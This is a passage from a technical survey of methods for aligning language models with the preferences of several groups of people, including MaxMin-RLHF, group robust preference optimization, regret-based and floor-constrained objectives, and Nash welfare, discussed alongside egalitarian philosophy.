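Proportional influence ignores how strongly people prefer a response and how they rank the responses below their first choice. A response that everyone ranks second gets a share of zero, even if it would be an excellent compromise. The weighted sum counts strength of preference and lower choices, provided that the groups' rewards are comparable. So the case for proportional influence is strongest when a developer distrusts the reward scale or thinks people are entitled to a share of the outcome regardless of how much they care.

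### Compromises that fixed weights can't reach

Some compromise responses do not maximise a weighted sum of group rewards for any choice of weights. Suppose response A is worth 1 to one group and 0 to another, response C is worth 0 to the first and 1 to the second, and response B is worth 0.4 to each. With weights $w$ and $1-w$, A scores $w$, C scores $1-w$ and B scores 0.4. Either A or C always scores at least 0.5, so no choice of weights selects B, although neither A nor C is better than B for both groups.

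Random policies remove this limit if only group values matter, since a coin toss between A and C gives each group 0.5 on average, more than B does. Mixing responses freely makes the set of attainable lists of group values convex (it has no dents), so every efficient point maximises a weighted sum for some weights. But the coin toss can't replace B if each user must get an acceptable answer every time.

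Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in their model of choices between two options, guaranteeing everyone a minimum value is the same as maximising a weighted sum with extra weight on the people the minimum protects. Maximin is a special case. In the housing example, population weights select J, which is worth 2 to tenants. If the city requires at least 4 for tenants and allows random policies, the best policy chooses J two thirds of the time and L one third of the time, and the average falls from 6.2 to 5.5. This policy also maximises a weighted sum in which the tenants' weight rises from 0.10 to 0.45 and the other weights stay the same.

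At those weights, J and L both score 6.9, so the weighted sum doesn't determine how often to use each. With slightly less weight on tenants, the policy that maximizes the sum always gives J, and with slightly more it always gives L. A KL penalty breaks the tie and makes the policy change gradually with the weights, but the policy can still be very sensitive to them. If A and C are the only responses and equally likely under the reference model, the policy gives A with probability $\sigma((2w-1)/\beta)$. At $\beta=0.1$, raising $w$ from 0.50 to 0.55 raises A's share from 50% to 73%. At $\beta=0.01$, raising $w$ to just 0.51 raises A's share to 88%. A developer who wants a particular compromise therefore usually can't set the weights by judgement and leave them fixed.

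Fixed weights also don't ensure that every group gains from training. In *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization*, Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to reach a goal for two raters, only one of whom wanted it to avoid certain regions. Training on a weighted combination of their true rewards raised one rater's reward by 0.84 standard deviations and lowered the other's by 0.40. The researchers' own method, which shifts probability only towards outcomes that no rater ranks lower, raised both, by 0.62 and 0.44. This is weak evidence against the weighted sum as an objective, because the policy trained on it also had the lowest average improvement of the three methods compared. That suggests the training failed to maximise the sum.

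## Training for the worst-served group

Instead of fixing the group weights in advance, a developer can let them change during training. Let the adversarial weights $\lambda_g$ be numbers that are never negative and add up to 1. A weighted average of the group values is lowest when all the weight sits on the worst-off group, so

$$\max_\pi\min_g V_g(\pi)=\max_\pi\min_\lambda\sum_g\lambda_g V_g(\pi).$$

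Maximin training can therefore alternate between improving the policy under the current group weights and moving weight towards whichever group the policy serves worst. Two methods from 2024 brought this idea to language models. MaxMin-RLHF compares groups by the estimated value each gets from the policy, while group robust preference optimization compares them by how badly the model predicts their choices.

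### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues start with one reward model per group, which they learn by clustering raters with expectation-maximisation. They then repeat two steps:

1. Estimate each group's value under the current policy, minus the KL penalty, and find the group with the lowest result.
2. Update the policy on that group's reward alone, with the same penalty. They use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for this stage.

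At each step, the worst-off group has a weight of 1 and every other group has a weight of 0. Over many steps, each group's share of the updates acts as its weight. Suppose two groups start with values of 0 and 1, and each update raises the chosen group's value by 0.3 and lowers the other's by 0.2. The first two updates go to the first group and bring both values to 0.6. A third update for the first group makes the values 0.9 and 0.4, and a fourth, for the second group, makes them 0.7 and 0.7. The groups then take turns. Stopping after the third update would leave a policy worth 0.9 to one group and 0.4 to the other, so the updates need to become small towards the end of training.

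The loop also needs every group's values to share a baseline. Preference comparisons don't determine that baseline, and the published algorithm has no step to set it. If one group's rewards are all 10 points too high, the loop may never train for that group. One remedy is to subtract each group's average reward under the reference model. The loop then trains for the group that has gained least from training, which may not be the group that is worst off.

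### The impossibility theorem

Chakraborty and colleagues motivate their method with what they call an impossibility result for training on a single pooled reward. For each group they define a gap: the group's KL-penalised value under the policy that is best for it, minus its value under the policy trained on the pooled reward. Just as the pooled reward stays a minimum distance from a distinctive group's own reward, the theorem puts a floor under this gap,

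$$\text{gap}_g\;\ge\; c\,\frac{\epsilon_g\,(1-\eta_g)}{\beta^2},$$

where $\eta_g$ is the group's share of the comparisons, $\epsilon_g$ measures how much more distinctive its choices are than those of other groups, and $c$ depends on the features and the policies the model can represent.

When groups conflict, any single policy falls short of what is best for at least one of them, and the theorem doesn't show that a maximin policy closes this gap. Suppose one group values response A at 1 and response B at −1, and another group values them the other way round. The reference model gives each response half the time, and $\beta=1$. If the first group supplies 80% of the comparisons, the pooled policy gives A 73% of the time. This leaves the minority 1.00 below its own optimum and the majority only 0.09 below. The maximin policy gives each response half the time, which leaves both groups 0.43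 below their optima.

The size of the bound is also less reliable than its direction. When the proof moves from a difference in rewards to a difference in policies, it drops the normalising constant from the exact solution. At that step, two rewards that differ only by a constant would count as producing different policies, although they produce the same one.

### Tests with simulated raters

The small test of MaxMin-RLHF used the GPT-2 film-review task that Mukherjee and colleagues later repeated. In the simulated choices, 80% favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary training on the pooled reward produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

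This was an easy case because a review can be both positive and short. The majority's choices hardly depended on length, and the minority's hardly depended on sentiment. Chakraborty and colleagues compared their method with the pooled reward and the untrained model, but not with an equally weighted sum of the two group rewards, which might have done just as well. The minority's share was also close to the smallest share at which the minority did nearly as well as the majority in the later repeat.

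The larger test used Tulu 2 and the simulated raters from the clustering experiment. The raters followed three pairs of opposed instructions: prefer answers that a primary-school pupil could follow or answers that only a PhD student could, concise answers or very informative ones, and friendly answers or unfriendly ones. The researchers varied the ratio of raters of the first type to raters of the second. On the first pair, the pooled reward model's accuracy for the minority had already dropped to 48.8% at a ratio of 2:1, and it fell to the 42% mentioned earlier at 10:1.

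They then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers to 50 prompts with those of the original Tulu 2, judging by each type's instruction. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained policy won.

| Training | Pupil | PhD | Concise | Informative | Friendly | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| Pooled, 1:1 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
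| Pooled, 2:1 | 57.8 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 51.7 | 55.6 | 48.9 |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 54.8 | 48.0 | 52.1 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 46.7 |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

At 6:1 and 10:1, pooled training left the minority worse off than no training in every pair, while MaxMin-RLHF beat the original model for all six types. But its reward models were trained on preferences from raters split evenly between the two types, so the last three rows differ from the first in data as well as objective. The fair comparison is with pooling at 1:1, which MaxMin-RLHF beat by 1 to 2 points for the first type in each pair and by 2 to 8 points for the second. With 50 prompts, chance alone typically moves a win rate by about 7 points.

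The test is therefore good evidence that pooling lopsided data harms a minority, but weak evidence that maximin works better than weighting both groups equally. Oddly, one policy scored well with both the raters who preferred friendliness and those who preferred the opposite. Training may have improved the answers in some way that GPT-4 rated highly under either instruction.

### Group robust preference optimization

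Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, do without reward models. (An unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm shares the method's abbreviation, GRPO.) They first add the group's name to the prompt, so that a prompt $x$ from group $g$ becomes $x_g$. They then look for the reward function whose worst-group loss is smallest, where a group's loss is the Bradley–Terry loss on its comparisons. Written in terms of the policy, each group's loss becomes the direct preference optimization loss on its own data:

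$$\mathcal L_g(\pi)=-\mathbb E_{(x_g,y_w,y_l)\sim D_g}\big[\log\sigma(\beta h_\pi)\big],\qquad h_\pi=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x_g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x_g)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x_g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x_g)}.$$

Here $D_g$ is the group's data, and $h_\pi$ measures how far training has moved the policy towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. The largest of several losses equals the largest weighted average of them, so the objective, which the paper calls GR-DPO, is

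$$\min_\pi\max_g\mathcal L_g(\pi)=\min_\pi\max_\lambda\sum_g\lambda_g\mathcal L_g(\pi).$$

Training for the worst-served group applies group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) to preference data. Group DRO trains a model to do as well as possible on the mixture of groups where it performs worst. Agnostic federated learning uses the same kind of objective for data spread across devices.

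After each round, the weights change by

$$\lambda_g\leftarrow\frac{\lambda_g\,e^{\eta\mathcal L_g}}{\sum_k\lambda_k\,e^{\eta\mathcal L_k}},$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. Suppose two groups have equal weights and losses of 0.4 and 0.9, and $\eta=1$. The exponentials are 1.49 and 2.46, so the new weights are about 0.38 and 0.62, and the policy's next update counts the second group's loss about 1.6 times as much as the first's. If the losses stayed the same, the second group's weight would be 0.73 after two rounds and over 0.99 after ten. Normally its loss falls as its weight rises, and the weights settle.

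The actual algorithm updates on one comparison at a time. It draws comparisons in proportion to group size and multiplies each loss by the total number of comparisons divided by the group's own number. A group with a tenth of the data is drawn a tenth of the time, but each of its comparisons counts ten times as much. This makes training noisier when a group is small. Ramesh and colleagues prove that, when the loss is convex (as when a developer trains only the model's last layer), the worst-group loss approaches its minimum at a rate of one over the square root of the number of steps. According to their bound, training on two groups takes about 50 times as many steps if the smaller has 1% of the data instead of half.

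Adaptive weights are useful because equal training doesn't produce equal results. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) used direct preference optimization on four base models, with the same training budget for each demographic group. Every group's fit improved, but the gap between the best- and worst-served groups widened on every attribute. Democrats started ahead of other political groups and gained more, and the political gap roughly doubled. Weights based only on group size can't correct this, because the groups already had equal budgets.

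#### The squared-loss variant

Direct preference optimization has a weakness that worst-group training inherits. Most datasets record one choice per pair of responses, so as far as the data show, the chosen response wins every time. The loss then keeps falling as the policy widens the gap between the two responses, whatever the KL penalty. Identity preference optimization (IPO) avoids this by giving the gap a finite target, and Ramesh and colleagues apply their weights to its loss to obtain GR-IPO:

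$$\min_\pi\max_\lambda\sum_g\lambda_g\,\mathbb E_{D_g}\Big[\big(h_\pi-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2\Big].$$

If only the last layer changes and the weights are held fixed, this is a weighted linear regression with an exact solution.

The first tests of both variants used artificial data, with two groups, eight possible responses and 300 comparisons. When the groups differed only in size (20% and 80%), weighting each comparison by the inverse of its group's size did almost as well as adaptive weights. Adaptive weights had a clearer advantage when one group's preferences were also harder to learn. In some of these tests, though, GR-IPO predicted choices better, with a lower worst-group loss, but had a higher reward error than ordinary IPO. Reward error is the true reward the worst-served group loses when the model picks the response it rates best.

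#### Survey answers from five countries

The language-model experiment used Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, and survey questions from GlobalOpinionQA. It covered Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 data points per country. Each prompt gave a country and a question, and the model had to answer with the letter of an option. The researchers first trained the model to give each country's most popular answer, then built comparisons in which that answer always beat another option picked at random.

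Over five runs, GR-IPO had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary IPO and higher accuracy for the worst-served country, and its losses were more even across countries. Ramesh and colleagues show these gains in graphs, not tables. The algorithm raised the weights of two countries that had lagged before preference training began. If the graphs number the countries in the order the paper lists them, these were Egypt and Japan, neither of which was among the two countries with the least data. The base model had apparently learned less about opinion in those countries, and weighting by group size would not have corrected this.

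### Worst loss and worst value

Ramesh and colleagues prove that when a label in the prompt identifies the group, the ordinary solution also solves the worst-case version of the KL-penalised reward problem. The same question from Egypt and from Japan becomes two different prompts, so improving the answer for one country doesn't worsen the answer for the other. As in the personalised version of the earlier example with responses A, B and C, nobody would need the compromise, and a welfare function would have no conflict to settle.

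When a policy is given the user's group, adaptive weights matter only because data, training time and model capacity are limited. They direct training toward groups whose preferences the model has learned badly. This is worth doing, but it is closer to fair personalisation than to maximin, and it requires the developer to know each user's group when the model is in use. MaxMin-RLHF trains a policy that isn't given the group, so it has to trade one group's value against another's.

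The other difference is that the weights respond to each group's loss, including the part that training can't remove. A policy that still equals the reference model has $h_\pi=0$ and predicts an even split on every pair, so each group starts with a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.693. Suppose 90% of one group's members agree on each pair, while another group's choices are coin flips. Training can lower the first group's loss to 0.325, but the second group's loss on new comparisons can't go below 0.693 because its choices are random. The second group therefore keeps gaining weight even after the model has nothing left to learn about it. If both losses stayed at these minimums, weights that started equal would become 0.025 and 0.975 after ten rounds at a step size of 1.

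The squared loss has the same problem. If a share $p$ of a group's choices favour one response, the lowest loss the policy can reach on that pair is $p(1-p)/\beta^2$, which is highest at an even split. The Gemma-2B experiment couldn't show this because its comparisons always favoured the most popular answer, so a country split 51 to 49 counted as unanimous.

The group with the highest loss can also differ from the group with the lowest reward. Suppose two groups' rewards are on a common scale. The first group values the two available responses at 10 and 9, and the second values them at 3 and −2. Maximin training protects the second group, which is worse off under any policy. But the first group's preference is mild, so its choices are harder to predict. The lowest achievable loss is about 0.58 for the first group and 0.04 for the second, so worst-group training puts its weight on the first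 group, even though its members would be content with either response.

Brodkey and colleagues point out that controlling the largest loss doesn't control how far each group is from its own best achievable loss, since a group below the maximum can still be far from its best. A natural correction is to subtract that best loss from each group's actual loss and base the weights on the remainder. The coin-flip group then has a remainder of zero and stops receiving weight. But the developer first has to estimate every group's best loss, which may mean training a separate model for each group, and the estimates will be least accurate for the smallest groups.

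An even split in a group's preferences doesn't always mean its members are indifferent. *No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences within a group follow a distribution, which direct preference optimization fails to reproduce. Its method estimates how common different beliefs are in the group, then trains on preferences that depend on those beliefs. In tests on artificial opinions and on film reviews, it matched the target distribution more closely. If half of a group firmly wants one answer and half firmly wants the other, a high loss suggests that the developer has defined the group too broadly, and giving the group more weight won't help.

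### Memorising small groups

Worst-group training assumes that a group's training loss indicates how well the model serves it. But a large network can memorise its training comparisons, and then every group's training loss approaches zero. The group weights have no differences in loss left to respond to, although losses on new comparisons may still differ widely. Small groups usually do worst, because a few hundred comparisons are easy to memorise and reveal little about the group's other preferences. A network can memorise even random choices, so an unpredictable group's training loss may fall when the model has learned nothing true about the group.

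Group DRO therefore needs regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data, for example by penalising large parameters or ending training early. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues stressed this in a 2019 paper that applied group DRO to image classifiers. In the Gemma-2B experiment, Ramesh and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth whenever the worst group's loss on held-out data had not improved for 4,000 steps. They also changed the countries' weights slowly, so that at the start of training a single comparison raised its country's weight by about 0.4% to 1% before rescaling.

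Another restraint limits the weights themselves. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that pure worst-case training may be too conservative and reduce average performance, so they also propose the mixed weights

$$(1-\chi)\,\mu_g+\chi\,\lambda_g,$$

where $\mu_g$ are fixed weights and $\chi$ runs from 0 (fixed weights only) to 1 (worst case only). With two equally weighted groups and $\chi=0.5$, neither group's weight can leave the range from 0.25 to 0.75, so a coin-flip group can't take over the training. They leave the choice of $\chi$ to future work. They also say that the method offers no significant advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are about equally hard to learn.

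### Newer versions

Later work on MaxMin-RLHF has mostly tried to improve the rewards it uses. Mukherjee and colleagues' shared-layer method, published in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026, keeps the maximin objective, and they report win rates up to 20% higher than the original method's. Those gains come from better estimates of small groups' preferences and don't show whether maximin is the right objective.

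*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) extends the group-robust approach to handle changes between training and use in the mix of groups, the wording of prompts and the preferences themselves. To handle changes in the mix of groups, it limits how far the group weights can move from the groups' shares of the training data. With shares of 80% and 20% and a limit of 0.1, the smaller group's weight can't exceed 0.3. To handle changes in wording, it trains on slightly distorted versions of each prompt's internal representation.

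The third approach assumes that a fraction $\rho$ of the recorded choices might be reversed, which adds a penalty on large gaps between responses. The best gap is then $\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, or about 2.9 when $\rho$ is 5%, and it falls to zero when $\rho$ reaches one half. A developer could set $\rho$ high for a group whose choices look random, which would remove the incentive to memorise them. That group's loss would still be 0.693, so training would keep increasing its weight up to the developer's limit.

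The experiments isolate the effect of the group weights by including a version of the method that uses only those weights, which has group robust preference optimization as a special case. They cover a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, each under five conditions. Group weights alone changed worst-group accuracy by between −0.5 and +1.3 percentage points compared with ordinary direct preference optimization. On the Qwen model, with no change between training and testing, the full method raised worst-group accuracy from 77.8% to 85.1%. Most of that gain came from distorting the prompts, which reached 83.8% on its own.

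The groups in this test were six clusters of similar texts from a dataset about emotions, not groups of people, and reward models supplied the preferences. A minority of people with firm, unusual views might gain more from extra weight than a cluster of texts does. Still, the result fits the concession by Ramesh and colleagues that their method makes little difference unless the groups differ in size or difficulty. A developer can check for that with little extra computation by comparing the groups' held-out losses after ordinary training.

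## Groups with extreme or hard-to-satisfy preferences

Maximin training puts weight on whichever group the policy serves worst. If no available response satisfies a particular group, the weight stays on that group, and even its slight preferences can determine the policy for everyone. This is the main objection to maximin.

Suppose a developer must choose between two policies for three equally weighted groups, whose values are on a common scale from 0 to 1. Policy $a$ gives the groups (0.9, 0.9, 0.28) and policy $b$ gives them (0.4, 0.4, 0.30). The most each group could get from a policy trained for it alone is (0.95, 0.95, 0.30).

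| Rule | $a$ | $b$ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.69 | 0.37 | $a$ |
| Nash welfare (geometric mean) | 0.61 | 0.36 | $a$ |
| Maximin (lowest value) | 0.28 | 0.30 | $b$ |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.55 | $a$ |

Under maximin, groups 1 and 2 each lose 0.5 so that group 3 can gain 0.02. Within the α family, $b$ wins only when α is above about 6.2. If one group has the lowest value under every available policy, maximin amounts to maximising that group's value alone. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) used reward models to predict how far each person would agree with a proposed consensus statement. It describes its maximin setting as maximising the expected agreement of the most dissenting person.

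Whether $b$ is unfair depends on why group 3 is so hard to please.

### Expensive tastes and unchosen needs

In *What Is Equality?*, Dworkin (1981) imagines a wealthy man dividing his estate among several children, one of them blind and another a playboy with expensive tastes. If the father wants his children to be equally satisfied, he has to leave extra money to these two. Dworkin thinks most people would accept this for the blind child, but not for someone who needs champagne to be as content as others are with beer. He concludes that equality should not mean equal welfare.

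Another of Dworkin's examples is closer to the case of reward scores. Jack and Jill have equal resources, similar health and similar day-to-day enjoyment, but Jill has a more demanding idea of a valuable life and rates her own as a failure. Dworkin sees no reason to take anything from Jack to raise Jill's rating, because the two differ in their beliefs and not in how their lives are going. A group that gives low scores because its raters are strict may be in Jill's position.

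Rawls applied maximin only to primary goods, so people with expensive tastes got nothing extra, which some critics thought unfair. *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (Cohen, 1989) quotes his reply that people have some part in forming their own ends, and that it is therefore reasonable to hold them responsible for their tastes and expect them to manage on a fair share.

Cohen would deny people extra resources for expensive tastes only if they could have avoided those tastes. He would give nothing extra to Dworkin's character Louis, who taught himself to need plovers' eggs and old claret. But he would subsidise Paul, who loves photography, can't afford it, and can't help hating fishing, which he could afford. He would also give a paralysed man a wheelchair, however happy the man is. Dworkin would not help Paul, and he denies that an unchosen wish always creates a claim. His example is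 Charles, who cares enormously about the survival of every species and is devastated when the community builds a useful dam that wipes out a small fish. Dworkin thinks Charles is entitled to a vote and a hearing, but not to compensation.

Groups of users can differ in the same ways. One group might want every answer in verse because its members enjoy it. Another might consist of blind people whose screen readers can't interpret diagrams, or speakers of a language that the model writes badly. Cohen's distinction gives the blind users and the speakers of that language a stronger claim than the group that wants verse, but maximin treats them all alike if their values are equally low. Cohen admits that in a great many cases it is unclear how far people are responsible for being hard to please. A religious group's preferences would be one such case, because they are formed partly by upbringing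 and partly by reflection.

### What a low score can reflect

A low reward score may reflect only the group's arbitrary baseline, not dissatisfaction. If a developer added 0.7 to all of group 3's rewards, its values would become 0.98 and 1.00, and maximin would pick $a$.

Careless rating can also make a group look badly served. Suppose the developer measures each group's gain relative to its value under the reference model, and training gives careful raters an answer they prefer by 1.5 points and careless raters an answer they prefer by 2. If the careless raters answer half the questions at random, their fitted gain is only about 0.8, as in the earlier example of noisy raters, so maximin gives them priority even though they gained more.

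Raters may also exaggerate on purpose. Suppose one policy gives two groups (0.9, 0.6) and another gives them (0.5, 0.8). Maximin picks the first. If members of group 2 pretend that the first policy is worth only 0.3 to them, maximin switches to the second, and they gain 0.2 while group 1 loses 0.4. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, concludes that serving people with conflicting preferences is partly a problem of mechanism design, which means designing rules that still work when people act strategically.

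Training a policy on group 3's reward alone is a useful check. If the group's value rises a lot, the group wants something the model can do but other groups dislike. If the value stays near 0.30, the model may lack the ability to serve the group, the group may be impossible to please, or the baseline may be wrong. The check doesn't distinguish needs from tastes or detect exaggerated preferences.

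### Regret in place of value

The same check supplies the number needed to calculate regret. If $V_g^*$ is the highest value any available policy gives group $g$, the min-max regret objective is

$$\min_\pi\max_g\big(V_g^*-V_g(\pi)\big).$$

In the example, the regrets are (0.05, 0.05, 0.02) under $a$ and (0.55, 0.55, 0) under $b$, so the objective picks $a$. As in Nash bargaining, adding a constant to one group's rewards doesn't affect the choice, because it cancels out. Rewards must still be in comparable units across groups, and the developer has to train or estimate a separate best policy for each group.

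Using regret assumes that a group has no complaint if it gets nearly the best available. That is reasonable for a group that nothing would satisfy. But if group 3 speaks a language that the developer left out of the training data, its best attainable value is 0.30 because of that omission, and a regret of 0.02 does not reflect the problem.

Regret also fails when a group wants something extreme that the model can provide. Suppose the developer discovers a policy $c$ that group 3 loves and the others hate. Each group's best attainable value is now 0.95.

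| Policy | Group values | Regrets | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | (0.9, 0.9, 0.28) | (0.05, 0.05, 0.67) | 0.67 |
| $b$ | (0.4, 0.4, 0.30) | (0.55, 0.55, 0.65) | 0.65 |
| $c$ | (0.05, 0.05, 0.95) | (0.90, 0.90, 0) | 0.90 |

Min-max regret now picks $b$, although the values of $a$ and $b$ haven't changed. When every group has the same best attainable value, the group with the lowest value always has the largest regret, so min-max regret and maximin make the same choice. If the developer allows random policies, both rules choose $c$ about 41% of the time and $a$ the rest, which gives every group a value of about 0.55. Groups 1 and 2 then get answers they hate about two times in five because group 3's preference is extreme. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) notes that a bound on regret for one set of available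 policies doesn't generally hold for another.

On a similar problem, Dworkin argues that people can reasonably regret lacking a fair share of resources, but not lacking the life of someone with an unfairly large share. The usual benchmark for regret is a policy trained for one group alone, which is about as large a share as a group could have. A fairer benchmark might be what each group would get if the groups took turns choosing the policy. Suppose groups 1 and 2 would both choose a policy worth (0.95, 0.95, 0.25), and group 3 would choose $c$. Taking turns would be worth 0.65 to groups 1 and 2 and 0.48 to group 3. The largest shortfall from these benchmarks is 0.20 under $a$ and 0.25 under $b$, so minimizing the largest shortfall again selects $a$. But giving each group equal turns already assumes a view about fair shares, as Dworkin says any such benchmark must, and a group could get more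 turns by splitting in two.

Another option is to limit which policies count as attainable. When Brodkey and colleagues compute a group's best fixed lottery, they consider only lotteries within a chosen KL divergence of a reference lottery. If the reference gives an extreme answer 1% of the time and the limit is 1, a lottery within the limit can give that answer at most about 36% of the time. If group 3's other answers are worth 0.28, its benchmark falls from 0.95 to about 0.52. Its regret under $a$ is then 0.24, well below the regret of 0.55 for groups 1 and 2 under $b$. The limit helps only if the reference is fair, because it would also lower the benchmark of a group whose legitimate needs the reference model rarely meets.

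Experiments have compared minimax regret with maximin on a related problem, in which a system is unsure what one person wants and considers several possible reward functions. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) found that minimax-regret policies lost far less than maximin policies, relative to the best policy for the person's true reward. In tests on synthetic data, *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) found that each rule did better on the measure it optimizes. These results don't show which rule is fairer between groups, because only one of the candidate rewards in these problems is real, whereas every group's reward belongs to actual people.

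### Normalising by the attainable range

A developer can also rescale each group's values so that 0 is the worst it could get from any available policy and 1 is the best:

$$\tilde V_g(\pi)=\frac{V_g(\pi)-V_g^{\min}}{V_g^*-V_g^{\min}}.$$

This rescaling removes the arbitrary constant and the arbitrary unit. Suppose the lowest attainable values are (0.05, 0.05, 0.20) and policy $c$ is not available. The rescaled values are (0.94, 0.94, 0.80) under $a$ and (0.39, 0.39, 1) under $b$, so maximin on rescaled values picks $a$.

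The method assumes that every group has the same amount at stake between its worst and best policies. If $a$ were the worst available policy for group 3, the group's rescaled value would be 0 under $a$ and 1 under $b$, and maximin would pick $b$. Rescaling would turn a difference of 0.02 into the largest possible one, so a nearly indifferent group would count as much as a passionate one. Adding $c$ has the same effect here as on regret. Group 3's rescaled values fall to 0.11 under $a$ and 0.13 under $b$, and maximin picks $b$.

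### Floors for protected groups

A developer can require a minimum value for a particular group and otherwise serve the population as a whole, instead of raising the lowest value as far as possible. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, maximise the expected reward of a target population, minus a KL penalty, while keeping a protected group's expected reward above a floor. Their method trains on $r_1+\lambda r_2$, where $r_1$ is the population's reward and $r_2$ is the protected group's, and raises $\lambda$ from zero until the group reaches the floor. If the group is already above the floor, $\lambda$ stays at zero.

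In the example without $c$, a floor of 0.25 for group 3 leaves the developer free to choose $a$. A floor of 0.29 requires $b$ half the time, which lowers groups 1 and 2 to 0.65. No policy can meet a floor of 0.35. Floors therefore work well when modest, but a floor close to the best attainable value gives a hard-to-satisfy group nearly as much power as maximin does. Latham and Moharrami's theory assumes that some policy exceeds the floor by a margin, and their upper limit on $\lambda$ grows as that margin shrinks. One version of their algorithm stops and reports the problem if it can't confirm that such a policy exists.

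A floor on a reward also needs a meaningful zero. Latham and Moharrami note that a developer could avoid needing one by requiring a minimum improvement over the reference model, but a group that the reference model serves very badly could improve by that much and still be badly served. Their guarantee also holds only on average over prompts, so it doesn't protect a group on any particular question.

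Latham and Moharrami tested the method on a dataset of about 74,000 training comparisons, using two criteria rather than two groups of people, with safety as the main objective and helpfulness as the protected one. They set the helpfulness floor at 70% of the way from the reference policy's score to the highest score achievable by choosing between two existing responses. The estimated helpfulness score rose from −0.887 to −0.648, just meeting the floor on the test data, and the safety score rose from −1.900 to −1.603. Since both scores rose, the test shows little about protecting a group whose wishes conflict sharply with everyone else's. Latham and Moharrami say that treating the constraint as protection for a group requires preferences from an identified group and a justified threshold, neither of which their method can supply.

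### Mixing and trimming

Ramesh and colleagues proposed mixing fixed and worst-case weights on group losses. A developer can do the same with values by maximising $(1-\chi)$ times the average plus $\chi$ times the lowest value. In the example, $b$ wins only if $\chi$ is above 0.94, so a small weight on the average prevents the worst result. The average makes sense only if the groups' rewards share a unit. The mixture also gives blind users the same protection as lovers of verse when the two groups' values are equally low.

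Trimming ignores the lowest value and maximises the next lowest. This picks $a$, by 0.9 to 0.4, and reduces the influence of a group whose ratings are faulty. But it also gives $a$ the same score as a policy worth (0.9, 0.9, 0), so the developer could abandon group 3 completely without lowering the objective. If the lowest group consists of people with an unmet need, trimming removes the protection that maximin was meant to give them. Averaging the two lowest values also picks $a$ (0.59 against 0.35), but it still counts group 3's value.

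### Preferences to harm others

Some groups are hard to satisfy because they want other people treated badly. Suppose group 3 scores every policy low unless the assistant refuses to help immigrants apply for benefits. Rawls held that pleasure in discriminating against people should not count in judging what is just. Cohen agrees, and thinks anyone who favours equal welfare should count only inoffensive welfare.

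Dworkin would exclude more preferences. He argues that nobody should receive extra resources for disliking an equal distribution, whether out of racism or a belief that talented people deserve more. He would also exclude benevolent preferences about how society treats others. If the satisfaction that benevolent people get from the relief of poverty counted, an objective that equalised satisfaction would have to give selfish people extra resources to compensate for not feeling it.

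A developer could apply part of this idea by having each group rate only answers to prompts that its own members sent. Group 3's views on how the assistant should treat immigrants would then have no effect on the group's value. This would also discard reasonable concerns about other people, such as doctors' views on the medical advice their patients receive. It would not exclude harmful requests, such as one for help harassing a neighbour, so the developer would still need a list of preferences that don't count.

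Such a list is hard to apply to comparisons, which record which answer a rater chose but not why. One rater may prefer an answer that leaves out immigrants' rights because it is shorter, and another because they are hostile to immigrants. Asking for reasons would help with honest raters, but hostile ones could say they wanted a shorter answer.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list anti-social preferences as a challenge for aligning AI with human preferences, and point out that expected utility theory has no criterion for which preferences are acceptable. Under their proposal, the people affected could agree on a norm against refusing to help immigrants with their applications. The assistant would then give this help no matter how low group 3's score fell, and a welfare function would choose only among the policies that the norm allows.

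## Training on Nash welfare and other intermediate objectives

A weighted sum keeps every group's weight fixed during training, while maximin moves all the weight to whichever group is worst off. For intermediate α, every group keeps some weight, and a group's weight rises as its value falls, so a group that is hard to satisfy can influence the policy without controlling it. Developers can train on these objectives with ordinary reward models and reinforcement learning, but training works badly when a group's value is close to zero or hard to estimate.

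### The gradient

Reinforcement learning moves the policy along the gradient, the direction of change that raises the objective fastest. Applying the chain rule to the formula for the α family gives

$$\nabla W_\alpha(\pi)=\sum_g m_g\,\nabla V_g(\pi),\qquad m_g=\frac{w_g}{V_g(\pi)^{\alpha}}.$$

The multiplier $m_g$ scales group $g$'s own gradient. For two equally weighted groups with values of 9 and 1, the worse-off group's multiplier is 9 times the other's under Nash welfare and 81 times at α = 2, the same ratios as before.

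Group values are expected rewards, so a developer gets the same gradient by training on a single score for each response,

$$r_m(x,y)=\sum_g m_g\,r_g(x,y),$$

with the multipliers held fixed for that step. Training on Nash welfare is therefore training on a weighted sum whose weights change with the policy. It settles at a policy that is the best one under its own multipliers. In the earlier example with P = (9, 1), Q = (6, 3) and R = (4, 3.5), only Q has this property. The multipliers in the table are for Nash welfare, scaled to add up to 1.

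| Current policy | Multipliers | Score of P | Score of Q | Score of R | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.10, 0.90 | 1.80 | 3.30 | 3.55 | R |
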